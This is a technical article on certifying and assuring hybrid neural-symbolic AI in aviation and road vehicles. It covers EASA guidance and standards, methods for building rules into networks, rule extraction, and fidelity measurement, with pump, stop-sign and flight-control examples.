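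The W still consists of two Vs, but the first now covers managing knowledge and scenarios as well as data. The second still covers implementation. For a symbolic system, it would be natural to check the statements and their consequences in the first V, and the engine's code and speed in the second. Speed matters because a reasoning engine can answer one question immediately and take far too long on another that looks similar.

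Issue 03 covers hybrid systems. According to slides published by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, EASA's taxonomy defines hybrid AI as techniques that mix learning with logic- and knowledge-based approaches or combine other types of AI. EASA also introduces the "AI constituent", a container that may hold part of a component or a group of components. It resembles an ordinary part from the outside so that engineers can fit it into their existing processes.

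What developers include in a constituent affects what they have to demonstrate. In the first section's example, a system adds two handwritten digits. If the network and the logic program form one constituent, developers can set a single requirement for the sum. If they form two, developers have to divide that requirement. The program should always add correctly, so for the sum to be right 99% of the time, the network needs to read each digit correctly about 99.5% of the time, assuming independent errors. Using two constituents takes more work, but it shows whether the network or the program caused an error. Developers also have to check how the network reads each digit, because a test of the sum alone would miss two errors that cancel out.

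EASA expects more evidence when a failure could do more damage. Issue 03 would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step if an AI system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good argument for this, since a small aircraft with an imperfect traffic detector may be safer than one whose pilot has no help at all, and strict requirements could keep the detector out of the aircraft. However, the estimate of the benefit depends on how well the detector performs, and a lower assurance level means less scrutiny of that performance. The case for lowering the level would be stronger if the evidence for the benefit came from operation. mefby reports that the paper allows for this by letting systems run in "shadow operations" to collect real-world data.

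### Rules and standards in late 2026

The concept papers are not binding, but EASA can refer to them in individual certification projects, and they show applicants early on what it may ask for. Binding requirements have to come through rulemaking. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act.

NPA 2025-07 has a narrower scope than Issue 03. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the NPA covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning (which looks for patterns in unlabelled data) in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA left reinforcement learning, knowledge-based technologies, hybrids and generative AI for later. This scope follows from EASA's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which takes Issue 02 as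 its basis.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

In parallel, industry is writing a joint standard for the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE, a European body for aviation standards, calls it ED-324, and its counterpart SAE International calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The document missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Companion reports on use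 cases and on gaps concerning reinforcement learning should follow by mid-2027.

| Document | Techniques covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | Machine learning | Published March 2024, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Comments closed March 2026, EASA's responses pending in September |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, includes hybrids | Comments closed 12 August 2026, not binding |
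| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning | Draft, target 31 December 2026 |

A company that wants to certify a hybrid therefore has much more guidance for the network than for the reasoning engine. For the engine and the combination, it has a proposed concept paper and whatever it can agree with EASA in its own project. If the symbolic part is a short program whose rules people can trace, developers may avoid this problem by certifying that part as conventional software and using learning assurance only for the network.

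### Whether developers can meet the objectives

EASA and several companies have tried the process on realistic applications. Cima and colleagues report that it worked in aviation projects beyond their own two. The examples in Issue 02 include visual landing guidance, an automatic taxiing system from a project with Boeing, climb and descent rate prediction for air traffic control, and damage detection in X-ray images. But Issue 02 notes that these projects applied the guidelines only partially. The projects are good evidence that the steps make sense to engineers, but weaker evidence that a team can complete all of them for one product.

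One reason is that EASA wrote objectives before there were agreed methods for meeting them. Issue 02 leaves some of the accepted methods open until research projects deliver results. The main one was Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA commissioned it to identify concrete ways of satisfying learning assurance. The project studied how to demonstrate the main claims that the W has to support: that data are complete and representative, that a model works on new inputs, and that it remains stable under small disturbances.

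Testing alone cannot establish some safety claims. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's system to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence through testing, a system would have to run for about three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 300 years. Conventional software cannot pass such a test either, but its developers can trace a chain of design decisions from the requirements to the code. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the shortcomings of existing standards to the shift from development driven by requirements to development driven by data.

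According to mefby, EASA holds that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning or reasoning system, so developers should limit and manage the remaining uncertainty. The declared domain limits some of it, and system design can limit more. Suppose a network and a separate radar each miss a dangerous aircraft once in 100,000 hours. Testers can check each rate in about 300,000 hours, which a fleet could achieve. If the failures are independent, both will rarely miss the same aircraft. This argument seems sound to me only where the second channel uses different physics, as radar does, since two networks trained on similar images are likely to miss the same aircraft.

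### Road vehicles

Falcini, Lami and Costanza arrived at a W separately in *Deep Learning in Automotive Software* (2017). They placed a V for developing data beside the usual V for developing software, because data and software both determine what a deep network does. Their W treats a dataset as a product with its own requirements, design and tests. EASA's W instead separates learning from implementation, although it includes most of the same work on data.

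The current reference for AI safety in road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, which supplements two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor or a coding error, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that are inadequate even though nothing has failed. A network that overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothing usually falls under ISO 21448. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers start from the safety requirements that the vehicle places on the AI system, refine them, and build an argument that the system meets them. Datasets have their own lifecycle, from requirements to maintenance, and developers return to earlier steps when tests or experience on the road reveal a weakness.

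A simple hybrid system can use both the conventional V and the learning lifecycle. Suppose a network looks for stop signs, and a deterministic program then checks whether the outline it found has eight sides. Engineers can specify the shape check completely, so they can develop it in an ordinary V, with a requirement for each function and a test for each requirement. The network follows the learning lifecycle, with data, training and statistical tests. At integration, testers have to examine how the two behave together.

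The results may be less favourable than the design suggests. Suppose the network finds 980 of 1,000 stop signs and falsely reports 50 signs in 10,000 images that contain none. The shape check removes 45 of the 50 false reports, but it also rejects 20 of the real signs the network found because a branch hides a corner of each. False reports fall from 50 to 5, while missed signs double from 20 to 40.

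The check makes the car safer if the hazard analysis finds that braking for no reason on a fast road is the greater danger. If the greater danger is driving through a junction, the check does harm, and engineers should let it lower the system's confidence in a sign but not discard the sign. Neither version of the check helps when the network fails to report a sign.

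## Putting rules into the network

The shape check for stop signs corrects the network's output but leaves the network unchanged. Developers can instead build expert knowledge into the network, as SLANN does before dynamic learning. They can translate rules into units and weights, penalise the network during training for breaking a rule, or add a layer that makes forbidden outputs impossible. These methods differ mainly in whether the rules still hold after training, and for which inputs.

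### From a rule to a unit

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) describes KBANN, an algorithm that builds a network from rules. Each conclusion becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a connection to it. A condition that must hold gets the weight *ω*, and one that must not hold gets −*ω*. Towell and Shavlik usually set *ω* to 4. If *P* conditions must hold, the unit's threshold is (*P* − ½)*ω*. The unit adds the weights of the conditions that are true, subtracts the threshold, and converts the result *z* into an output between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

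The pump's rule was to shut down if it was overheated and not in test mode. Overheating has a weight of 4 because it must be true, and test mode has a weight of −4 because it must be false. The threshold is 2 because only one condition must be true.

| Overheated | Test mode | Sum minus threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4 − 2 = 2 | 0.88 |
| No | No | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 − 4 − 2 = −2 | 0.12 |
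| No | Yes | −4 − 2 = −6 | 0.002 |

If the controller stops the pump whenever the output exceeds 0.5, the unit follows the rule in all four cases.

Several rules can lead to the same conclusion. The pump, for example, also has to stop at a critical temperature in any mode. KBANN gives each rule with more than one condition its own unit and connects these units to an OR unit with a threshold of *ω*/2. If all the conditions fed a single unit, half the conditions of one rule and half of another could together trigger a shutdown that neither rule requires. The method accepts only rules without variables, so it can express "every pump connected to a hot pump must stop" only by listing the pumps. The rules also cannot be circular.

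An output of 0.88 falls short of a full "true" value of 1, and these shortfalls can add up when rules build on each other. Suppose a rule has five conditions, each supplied by another rule with an output of 0.88. The unit receives 5 × 4 × 0.88 = 17.6, which is below its threshold of 18, so its output is only about 0.4 although all five conditions hold. With *ω* = 8 the output would be about 0.96, but large weights make a unit learn slowly. Developers should therefore compare the new network with its rules before they train it. Checking every combination of ten yes-or-no inputs takes only 1,024 tests.

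### How training changes an inserted rule

KBANN is designed so that training can change the rules. It adds inputs that experts consider relevant, even if no rule mentions them, and adds connections with weights close to zero between neighbouring levels of units. The pump's shutdown unit would therefore have a connection from the vibration sensor that has almost no effect at first.

In the earlier example, training narrowed the shutdown rule because almost every overheated pump in the data was also vibrating. In this unit, the weight for overheating could fall from 4 to 1.8 while the weight for vibration rises from 0 to 1.8. An overheated, vibrating pump still gives 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, for an output of 0.83. A pump that overheats without vibrating gives 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, for an output of 0.45, so it keeps running.

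Towell and Shavlik wanted this freedom because they expected the initial rules to be wrong. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. The rules they took from the biological literature identified none of the 53 promoters in their data. After training on 80 examples, the network built from those rules misclassified 7.5% of new sequences. With very few training examples, KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. The difference shrank with more data, and on a second, larger DNA task the ordinary network ended up with an error rate about two points lower than KBANN's.

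These results suggest that inserted rules help most where examples are scarce, as they often are for dangerous situations. But the tests measured average accuracy, which can hide the loss of a rule that rarely applies.

Towell and Shavlik also inserted rules with deliberate errors. When they inverted about 30% of the conditions, the trained network did worse than one that had started with no rules. Adding superfluous conditions did little harm, even at a rate of one for every two genuine ones. In a safety function, however, a superfluous condition can be the dangerous error, as "and vibrating" is for the pump, so the rules still need hazard analysis before insertion.

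Developers can discourage such changes by penalising weights that move away from their initial values. Towell and Shavlik give this formula, though they did not use it in the experiments above:

penalty = *λ* ∑ (*w* − *w*₀)² / (1 + (*w* − *w*₀)²)

Here *w*₀ is a weight's initial value, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 0.5*λ* for a weight that moves by 1, 0.83*λ* for one that moves by 2.2 (as the overheating weight did), and 0.99*λ* for one that moves by 10. Because the penalty on each weight never exceeds *λ*, strong enough evidence in the data can still move a weight any distance.

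Freezing the units that represent a rule is stricter. In the network for the second DNA task, Towell and Shavlik fixed the units that represented definitions, so training could not change their thresholds or incoming weights. A frozen shutdown unit computes its rule for every input, but training can still remove its influence on later units. Developers would therefore also have to protect its path to the final output and limit any other connections that could outweigh it. The meaning of "overheated" can also drift if earlier layers produce it. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), Towell and Shavlik found that the meanings of units were usually quite stable after training but acknowledged that this might not be true in general.

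### Penalties for breaking a rule

A deep network for images usually has no units that correspond to an expert's conditions, so developers apply rules to its outputs. Chiatti and colleagues order the options by how much assurance they give. The weakest option is a network trained without any requirements, which developers then have to validate from outside. The strongest is an architecture that makes breaking the requirement impossible. Penalties and constraint layers lie in between.

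The best-known penalty of this kind is the semantic loss, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived from a short list of axioms. For a rule *K* it is, up to a constant factor:

semantic loss = −ln ∑ ∏ *p*(*yᵢ*), where the sum covers every combination *y* that satisfies *K*

Each *yᵢ* is the value, true or false, of one output, and *p*(*yᵢ*) is the probability the network assigns to that value. The sum is therefore the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule if each is drawn at random with these probabilities. The loss is zero when the outputs are certain to satisfy the rule, and it grows as that becomes less likely. Developers multiply the loss by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary training loss. Two formulas with the same logical meaning always give the same semantic loss, which is not true of many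 penalties based on fuzzy logic.

Suppose a network receives a thermal image of the pump and a photograph of its control panel. It outputs a probability of 0.9 that the pump is overheated, 0.1 that it is in test mode, and 0.3 that it should shut down. Only one of the eight combinations breaks the rule: overheated, not in test mode and no shutdown. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.567. The other seven combinations satisfy the rule and have a total probability of 0.433, so the loss is −ln 0.433 = 0.84.

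Training can reduce this loss to 0.08 by raising the shutdown probability to 0.9, or to 0.07 by lowering the probability of overheating to 0.1. The penalty is therefore slightly smaller for a network that fails to detect the overheating than for one that responds to it. Labelled images of overheated pumps would counteract this, but developers often use rules because they lack such labels.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) show that a network can obey a rule without learning to recognise the digit it defines. They removed every label for the handwritten digit 6 and instead supplied a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network trained with the semantic loss never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it obeyed the rule on all the test images of 6s without recognising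 any of them. Testing only for compliance with the rule would not have revealed this failure.

Other ways of connecting the rule to the network did better. The DeepStochLog framework recognised 97.7% of the 6s, and Takemura and Inoue's own method recognised 92.3%. On a second set of digits, these figures fell to 56.6% and 42.4%.

Penalties can still be very useful. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path through a small grid and penalized outputs that were not connected paths. The penalty raised the share of valid paths from 7% to 70%, and the share of completely correct ones from 6% to 29%. Developers can also apply penalties to unlabelled recordings. With only 100 labelled digits, a penalty based on the rule that each image shows exactly one digit raised accuracy from 78% to 98%. Much of that gain probably came from making the network's outputs less uncertain, because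 a simpler penalty on uncertainty reached 96%.

The penalty acts only during training, so it adds no computation in operation, but it also doesn't guarantee that the network will follow the rules on new inputs. In the grid task, 30% of the outputs were still not valid paths.

The amount of computation a rule adds to training depends on the rule. Three binary outputs have eight combinations, but 50 have more than 10¹⁵, too many to add up one by one. Xu and colleagues therefore compile the rule into a circuit that reuses intermediate results, and the computation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For some rules, even the compilation is intractable in theory.

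### Layers that exclude forbidden outputs

The same kind of circuit can enforce the rule exactly. A semantic probabilistic layer sits at the end of the network and calculates

*p*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) × *c*(*y*) / *Z*

where *q*(*y*) is the probability that the network gives to a combination of outputs, *c*(*y*) is 1 if the combination obeys the rule and 0 if it does not, and *Z* is the total probability of all permitted combinations. For the pump, the layer sets the forbidden combination to zero and divides the others by 0.433. The shutdown probability rises from 0.30 to 0.69. The most probable combination is now that the pump is overheated, is not in test mode and should shut down.

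This guarantee covers every input, including ones unlike anything in the training data. It also holds when the network's weights change, such as when they are rounded to run on aircraft hardware, as long as the layer still works correctly. But it applies only to the symbols the network supplies, so if the network classifies a hot pump as cool, the layer lets the pump keep running.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 18 tasks as part of a study of rules written by language models. The table shows results for four of the tasks, using the correct, expert-written rules. Consistency is the share of test outputs that obey the rules, and F1 is a correctness score with a maximum of 1.

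| Task | Consistency without rules | With penalty | With exact layer | F1 without rules | With penalty | With exact layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes (BDD-OIA) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Restaurant reviews (CEBaB) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Patterns of shapes (Kand-Logic) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

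The penalty's effect varied widely between tasks. Consistency rose from 0.06 to as much as 0.97 when the network ranked types of sushi by a person's preferences, but only from 0.11 to at most 0.42 on sudoku. All these runs weighted the penalty and the ordinary loss equally, and a heavier penalty might have raised consistency further. The exact layer reached 1.00 on all 18 tasks.

In most cases the exact layer caused little loss of accuracy. The clear exception was CIFAR-100, where F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.35. The constraint may not explain the whole drop, because the models with and without the layer also had different final stages. Outputs that satisfied the constraint could still be wrong. On the sushi task, the layer always produced a valid ranking, but F1 was only 0.29.

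An exact layer enforces a wrong rule just as reliably as a right one. In another driving task, Bortolotti and colleagues used a faulty set of rules from a language model, and every prediction broke the correct rules. In a task with shapes, a formula that was too strict permitted only 2% of the valid combinations, so the layer could not output many of the right answers and F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.45. Formulas that were too loose did much less damage, because the network mostly learned from the data to avoid the combinations that the rule should have excluded. However, the network is not guaranteed to avoid them on unfamiliar inputs.

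Contradictory rules can also prevent the system from reporting a real fault. In the earlier example, the rules required an overheated pump that cools a reactor both to stop and to keep running. No combination in which that pump is overheated obeys both rules, so the layer gives that situation a probability of zero and the system can never report it. Analysts can look for such cases before training by checking that every physically possible situation has at least one permitted output.

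The layer also has to evaluate its circuit for every input in operation, whereas a penalty needs the circuit only in training. The circuit can become too large to use if the rules are complicated. Bortolotti and colleagues had to discard some problems from an existing collection of constraint problems they adapted for their study because the circuits were too large.

### Limits on numerical outputs

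Controllers also output numbers, and the permitted range often depends on the situation. Suppose the pump may run at full speed up to 80 °C, and its speed limit drops by two percentage points for every degree above that. At 90 °C the limit is 80% of full speed. If the network proposes 95%, a projection layer replaces it with the nearest permitted value, 80%.

HardNet does this for affine constraints, in which each limit compares a weighted sum of the outputs with a fixed number. According to *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025), it uses a single formula to correct violations without disturbing the limits the output already meets. In *CAffNet* (2026), Zhao, Lee and colleagues allow any number of such constraints and train the correction together with the network. They prove that the limits hold for all inputs and that the network can still approximate as wide a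 range of functions as before. They argue that adding the correction only after training can lead to worse solutions, because training does not adapt the network to it.

Other shapes of constraint are harder to enforce. *Pinet* (2025) handles convex sets, in which any point between two permitted outputs is also permitted. A car's possible paths to the left and right of an obstacle do not form a convex set, because the path halfway between them hits the obstacle. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) accepts nonlinear constraints and corrects the output in repeated small steps. Under certain mathematical conditions, it satisfies the constraints to within a tolerance that developers specify. Engineers would therefore set the limit slightly inside the real one, and would have to allow time for the steps in a controller with a fixed deadline.

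A projection layer can also make learning harder. In the pump example, proposals of 81% and 95% both become 80%, so training receives no signal that 81% was closer. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand less about how well training converges when such a layer changes the output substantially. Like logical rules, the limit also depends on accurate measurements.

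### Requirements built into the architecture

Developers can also choose a network structure that meets the requirement whatever values its trainable weights take. Suppose every weight on the way from the thermometer to the shutdown output must be zero or positive, and the output of each unit rises with its input. A higher temperature can then never make a shutdown less likely, whatever the training data contain. Such a network needs no extra computation in operation. However, this structure does not guarantee that the pump will stop at 90 °C.

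Chiatti and colleagues give examples from physics, such as networks that respect rotational symmetry and networks that conserve energy by construction. They note that these guarantees depend on the assumed structure being correct. A network that conserves energy would be wrong about a pump that has just been switched off, because friction slows the pump down. Similarly, an architecture that prevents the shutdown output from falling as temperature rises would be wrong for a pump that moves heavy oil, which can be damaged when it is too cold because the oil thickens. No amount of data on cold pumps would let the network learn to stop a pump for being cold while letting a warmer one run.

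## Extracting rules from the trained network

When training can change inserted rules, developers need to find out which rules the trained network follows. They can do this with rule extraction, which SLANN uses to prepare the network's knowledge for hazard analysis. Developers choose a vocabulary for the rules, derive candidate rules, simplify them and measure how closely they match the network. Experts then review the rules, and analysts either examine them for hazards or correct them and reinsert them into a network.

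### Choosing the vocabulary

Extracted rules can contain only the terms that developers provide. Suppose the pump network has learned to react when the temperature rises by 5 °C within a minute. If the terms include the current temperature but not its rate of change, no extracted rule can express this behaviour, however good the extraction algorithm is.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, measured how the choice of input features affects how closely extracted rules match the network. They took networks that steer five to seven simulated drones towards targets on a grid and converted each one into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and each path through it amounts to a rule. Trees that used the 14 raw numbers each drone observes, such as its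 position and velocity, chose the same action as the network 78.2% of the time. With 50 features that the researchers designed, including the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within radio range, agreement rose to 97.9%.

Rules can also refer to the network's own units. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool that uses decision trees to learn which units are on or off when a network gives a particular answer. One rule might be "if unit 12 is on and unit 40 is off, the network reports a pedestrian". The tool tests these rules statistically and can submit them for proof. This avoids writing rules about pixels, but an analyst cannot examine such a rule for hazards without knowing what those units respond to.

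### Reading rules from the weights

Decompositional methods translate a network's weights into rules, one unit at a time. Suppose one unit in the pump network indicates a failing bearing. Its inputs are strong vibration (weight 4.2), a hot bearing (3.9), high motor current (4.1) and test mode (0.1). Each input is 1 if true and 0 if false, and the unit switches on when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 6.

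The most direct method is to search for every set of inputs that is enough to switch the unit on. Any two of the first three inputs are enough here, but no single input is, so the search produces three rules with two conditions each. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If a unit needed any 10 of 20 equally weighted inputs, the search would produce 184,756 rules.

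Towell and Shavlik developed the M-of-N method to avoid this. It looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true", and the time it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs per unit. For the bearing unit, it works as follows:

1. Group similar weights. The weights 4.2, 3.9 and 4.1 form one group, and 0.1 is on its own.
2. Replace the weights in each group with their average, which is about 4.07 for the large ones.
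3. Remove groups that make no difference. The large weights can add up to 0, 4.07, 8.13 or 12.2, and adding 0.1 never takes the sum past 6, so test mode drops out.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, in case the earlier steps changed when units switch on. The bearing unit does not need this.
5. Write down the rule: the unit is on if 4.07 times the number of true conditions exceeds 6.
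6. Simplify it: the unit is on if at least two of strong vibration, a hot bearing and high motor current are true.

This rule matches the unit for all 16 combinations of its inputs. An analyst can now ask whether a hot bearing should be enough on its own, a question that would have been hard to think of from the four weights alone.

In Towell and Shavlik's DNA task, the method reduced a network with about 3,000 connections to nine rules, while their version of the exhaustive search produced 322 on average. The nine rules no longer contained the experts' conditions about the twist of the DNA. In a safety-critical system, analysts would have to find out whether the network had learned to ignore such a condition or the extraction had lost it. Here the network had probably learned from the data to ignore the conditions, because a method that revised the same rules without a neural network also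 dropped them.

The method assumes that every unit's output is close to 0 or 1. Suppose earlier units supply the inputs to the bearing unit, and vibration and a hot bearing both have a value of 0.7. Most people would count both as true, but the sum is 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.7 × 3.9 = 5.67, so the unit stays off. If vibration has a value of 1 and the other two large inputs have values of 0.4, the sum is 7.4 and the unit switches on, even though only one condition is clearly true.

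Small weights can also add up. If the unit had 20 inputs with a weight of 0.1, they could contribute 2 in total, and high motor current alone would then bring the sum to 6.1. The M-of-N method also removes a group if no training example needs it, so it would drop all 20 inputs if this combination never occurred in the data, even though the network would still respond to the combination in operation. Towell and Shavlik attribute most differences between the rules and the network to such accumulations of small weights.

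Thrun points out that methods of this kind depend on sparse connections and outputs close to 0 or 1, which often require special training or network design. Networks built from rules come close to meeting these conditions, but most others do not. Thrun's alternative, validity interval analysis, calculates which outputs are possible when the inputs lie within given ranges. It can therefore check a proposed rule against the whole network without assigning a meaning to each unit.

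### Querying the network

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They run it on many inputs, record its outputs and fit rules to the results, so they work with any type of network. An early example is TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s to build decision trees. Few training examples reach the lower branches of a tree, so TREPAN generates more inputs that satisfy the conditions of a branch and runs the network on them.

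Controllers pose an additional problem because their actions affect which situations they face next. If a tree steers a car slightly too far to the right, the car may soon be in a position the network never reached and for which the tree has no examples. VIPER, published in 2018, addresses this by letting the tree take control in simulation. It records the situations the tree gets into, along with what the network would have done in each, and fits a new tree to the enlarged set of examples. It gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would have worse consequences.

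VIPER was designed for a single controller. Farooq and Iqbal study several drones that send each other messages. They fit a standard type of decision tree to 100,000 recorded decisions. A tree with up to 15 levels has about 1,800 questions per drone, and one with up to 20 levels has about 4,200.

Kurd and Kelly considered the pedagogical approach too weak to show that a network performs the right function, and preferred decompositional methods, which examine its units and weights. Their objection is convincing for a network that stays in service, since a tree fitted to 100,000 decisions is evidence only about those decisions and similar ones. But decompositional methods also approximate, as the bearing unit shows. Their main advantage is that an analyst can calculate from the weights which inputs could break a rule and then test those inputs.

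### Making the rules readable

People can follow any single path through a decision tree but may not understand the whole tree. Ringer and Tokic (2026) note in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that trees extracted from controllers often remain too large to understand reliably. An analyst who spent one minute on each of the 4,201 endpoints in one of the larger drone trees would need 70 hours for a single drone. Summaries can help, for example by showing that 18% of the questions in the drone trees concern the distance to the nearest target. This indicates which input the controller relies on most, but not what it does in a particular emergency.

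Ringer and Tokic study pruning, which simplifies a tree after extraction by removing branches. How developers choose those branches matters for safety. Suppose the pump tree has a branch for critical temperatures that applies to one reading in 10,000. Removing it would lower agreement with the network by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a method based only on average agreement would probably remove it. Developers could exempt branches that the hazard analysis identifies as important.

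A smaller set of rules can be at least as faithful to the network as a larger one. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) extracts rules from networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. The method first looks for minimal sets of facts that are sufficient for the network's decision, then builds its rules from these sets. The table compares it with an earlier method, LogicXGNN, at the same maximum tree depth.

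| Dataset | Agreement, new method | Rules | Agreement, LogicXGNN | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial graphs) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

On the three citation datasets, the new method produced far fewer rules and matched the network better, so a suitable vocabulary can make rules both easier to read and closer to the network's behavior. However, the networks were simple and lacked the nonlinear steps between layers that most deep networks have. On Cora, the rules still gave a different answer from the network for about one paper in eleven.

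### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted rules and the network give the same output:

fidelity = (number of test inputs with the same output) / (number of test inputs)

Accuracy compares the extracted rules' outputs with the correct answers. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) notes that researchers often use terms such as "fidelity" for agreement with the training data rather than with the network.

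Similar accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which extracts logic programs from networks, reports 96.3% accuracy for one network with 128 hidden units and 94% for its rules, and treats such closeness as a sign of high fidelity. If the rules repeated all the network's mistakes and added a few of their own, the two would disagree on 2.3% of inputs. But if the network and the rules made their mistakes on entirely different inputs, they would disagree on 3.7% + 6% = 9.7%. Given these accuracy figures, fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%.

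High fidelity can also hide exactly the cases that analysts are looking for. Towell and Shavlik compared their M-of-N rules with the networks on the training examples:

| DNA task | Fidelity overall | Fidelity where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 99% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | 93% | 31% |

The networks made few mistakes on these examples, so the low figures barely affected the averages. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so whenever the network was wrong and the rules disagreed with it, the rules were right. An analyst who read only the rules would have missed most of the network's mistakes.

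Even perfect agreement in a test leaves some uncertainty. If the rules and the network disagree on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

For 10,000 tests, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. If none of the 10,000 tests produces a disagreement, we can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the disagreement rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If the pump network makes one decision per second, there could still be up to about 26 disagreements a day. After *n* tests without a disagreement, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million such tests.

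Three million tests may be feasible, because measuring fidelity does not require labelled data. Developers only need to run the rules and the network on the same inputs and compare the results. But the inputs must be independent and come from the conditions in which the system will operate, which is hard to arrange for rare events. Suppose the rules match the pump network on 100,000 sensor readings, of which 500 lead to a shutdown. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 3 in 100,000 for all readings, but 3 in 500, or 0.6%, for those that lead to a shutdown. Developers should therefore measure fidelity separately for each safety-critical output and collect more test inputs for the rare ones.

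A fidelity figure also does not measure how serious the disagreements are. At 97.9%, a drone's tree would choose a different action from its network about four times in 200 steps. Some of these differences may be harmless, such as a choice between two equally good routes to a target, but a single wrong step next to another drone can cause a collision. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also simulated the original networks. On the safety properties they had verified for the trees, the networks' results differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points. Because the verification applies only to the trees, the evidence that the networks are safe comes from these simulations.

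### NASA's adaptive flight controller

NASA used rule extraction to examine a network that changed during flight. Its Intelligent Flight Control System, developed with Boeing and other partners, flew on a heavily modified F-15. One network, trained in advance, estimated how the aircraft would respond to its controls. A second network, a dynamic cell structure, adapted in flight to changes such as a failed control surface. It divided the possible flight conditions into cells around central points and could move the points or add new ones as it learned.

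Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, derived one rule from each cell. Their algorithm collects the data points that fall into a cell and records the smallest and largest value of each variable. One rule covers speeds from Mach 0.739 to 0.774, altitudes from 20,271 to 21,234 feet, and narrow ranges for the angles at which the aircraft meets the air. In those conditions, a coefficient of the aircraft's pitch stability lies between 0.346 and 0.409.

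The team compared the rules with the project's requirements and interface documents. For example, if developers start a network with unsuitable initial values, it may form cells outside the aircraft's intended flight conditions, which the ranges in the rules would reveal. Engineers can also compare the rules for neighbouring cells to see whether the coefficients change smoothly, a goal the project had not stated as a precise requirement. Darrah and colleagues considered these comparisons worthwhile, but they describe faults the rules could expose and do not report finding one.

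It is also unclear how well the rules matched the flight network. On a standard dataset of 150 iris flowers, rules extracted from a network of the same type agreed with it on 82% of classifications. Darrah and colleagues give no such figure for the simulated flight data because they were still working on a way to measure accuracy for continuous outputs. A rule that gives a range for a coefficient can be correct without determining the network's exact output.

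The rules can also leave gaps because their limits come from recorded data points, not from the true boundaries of the cells. The rule described above starts at 20,271 feet, while the next one ends at 20,264 feet. None of the three rules printed in the paper covers 20,268 feet, although the network would produce an output at that altitude.

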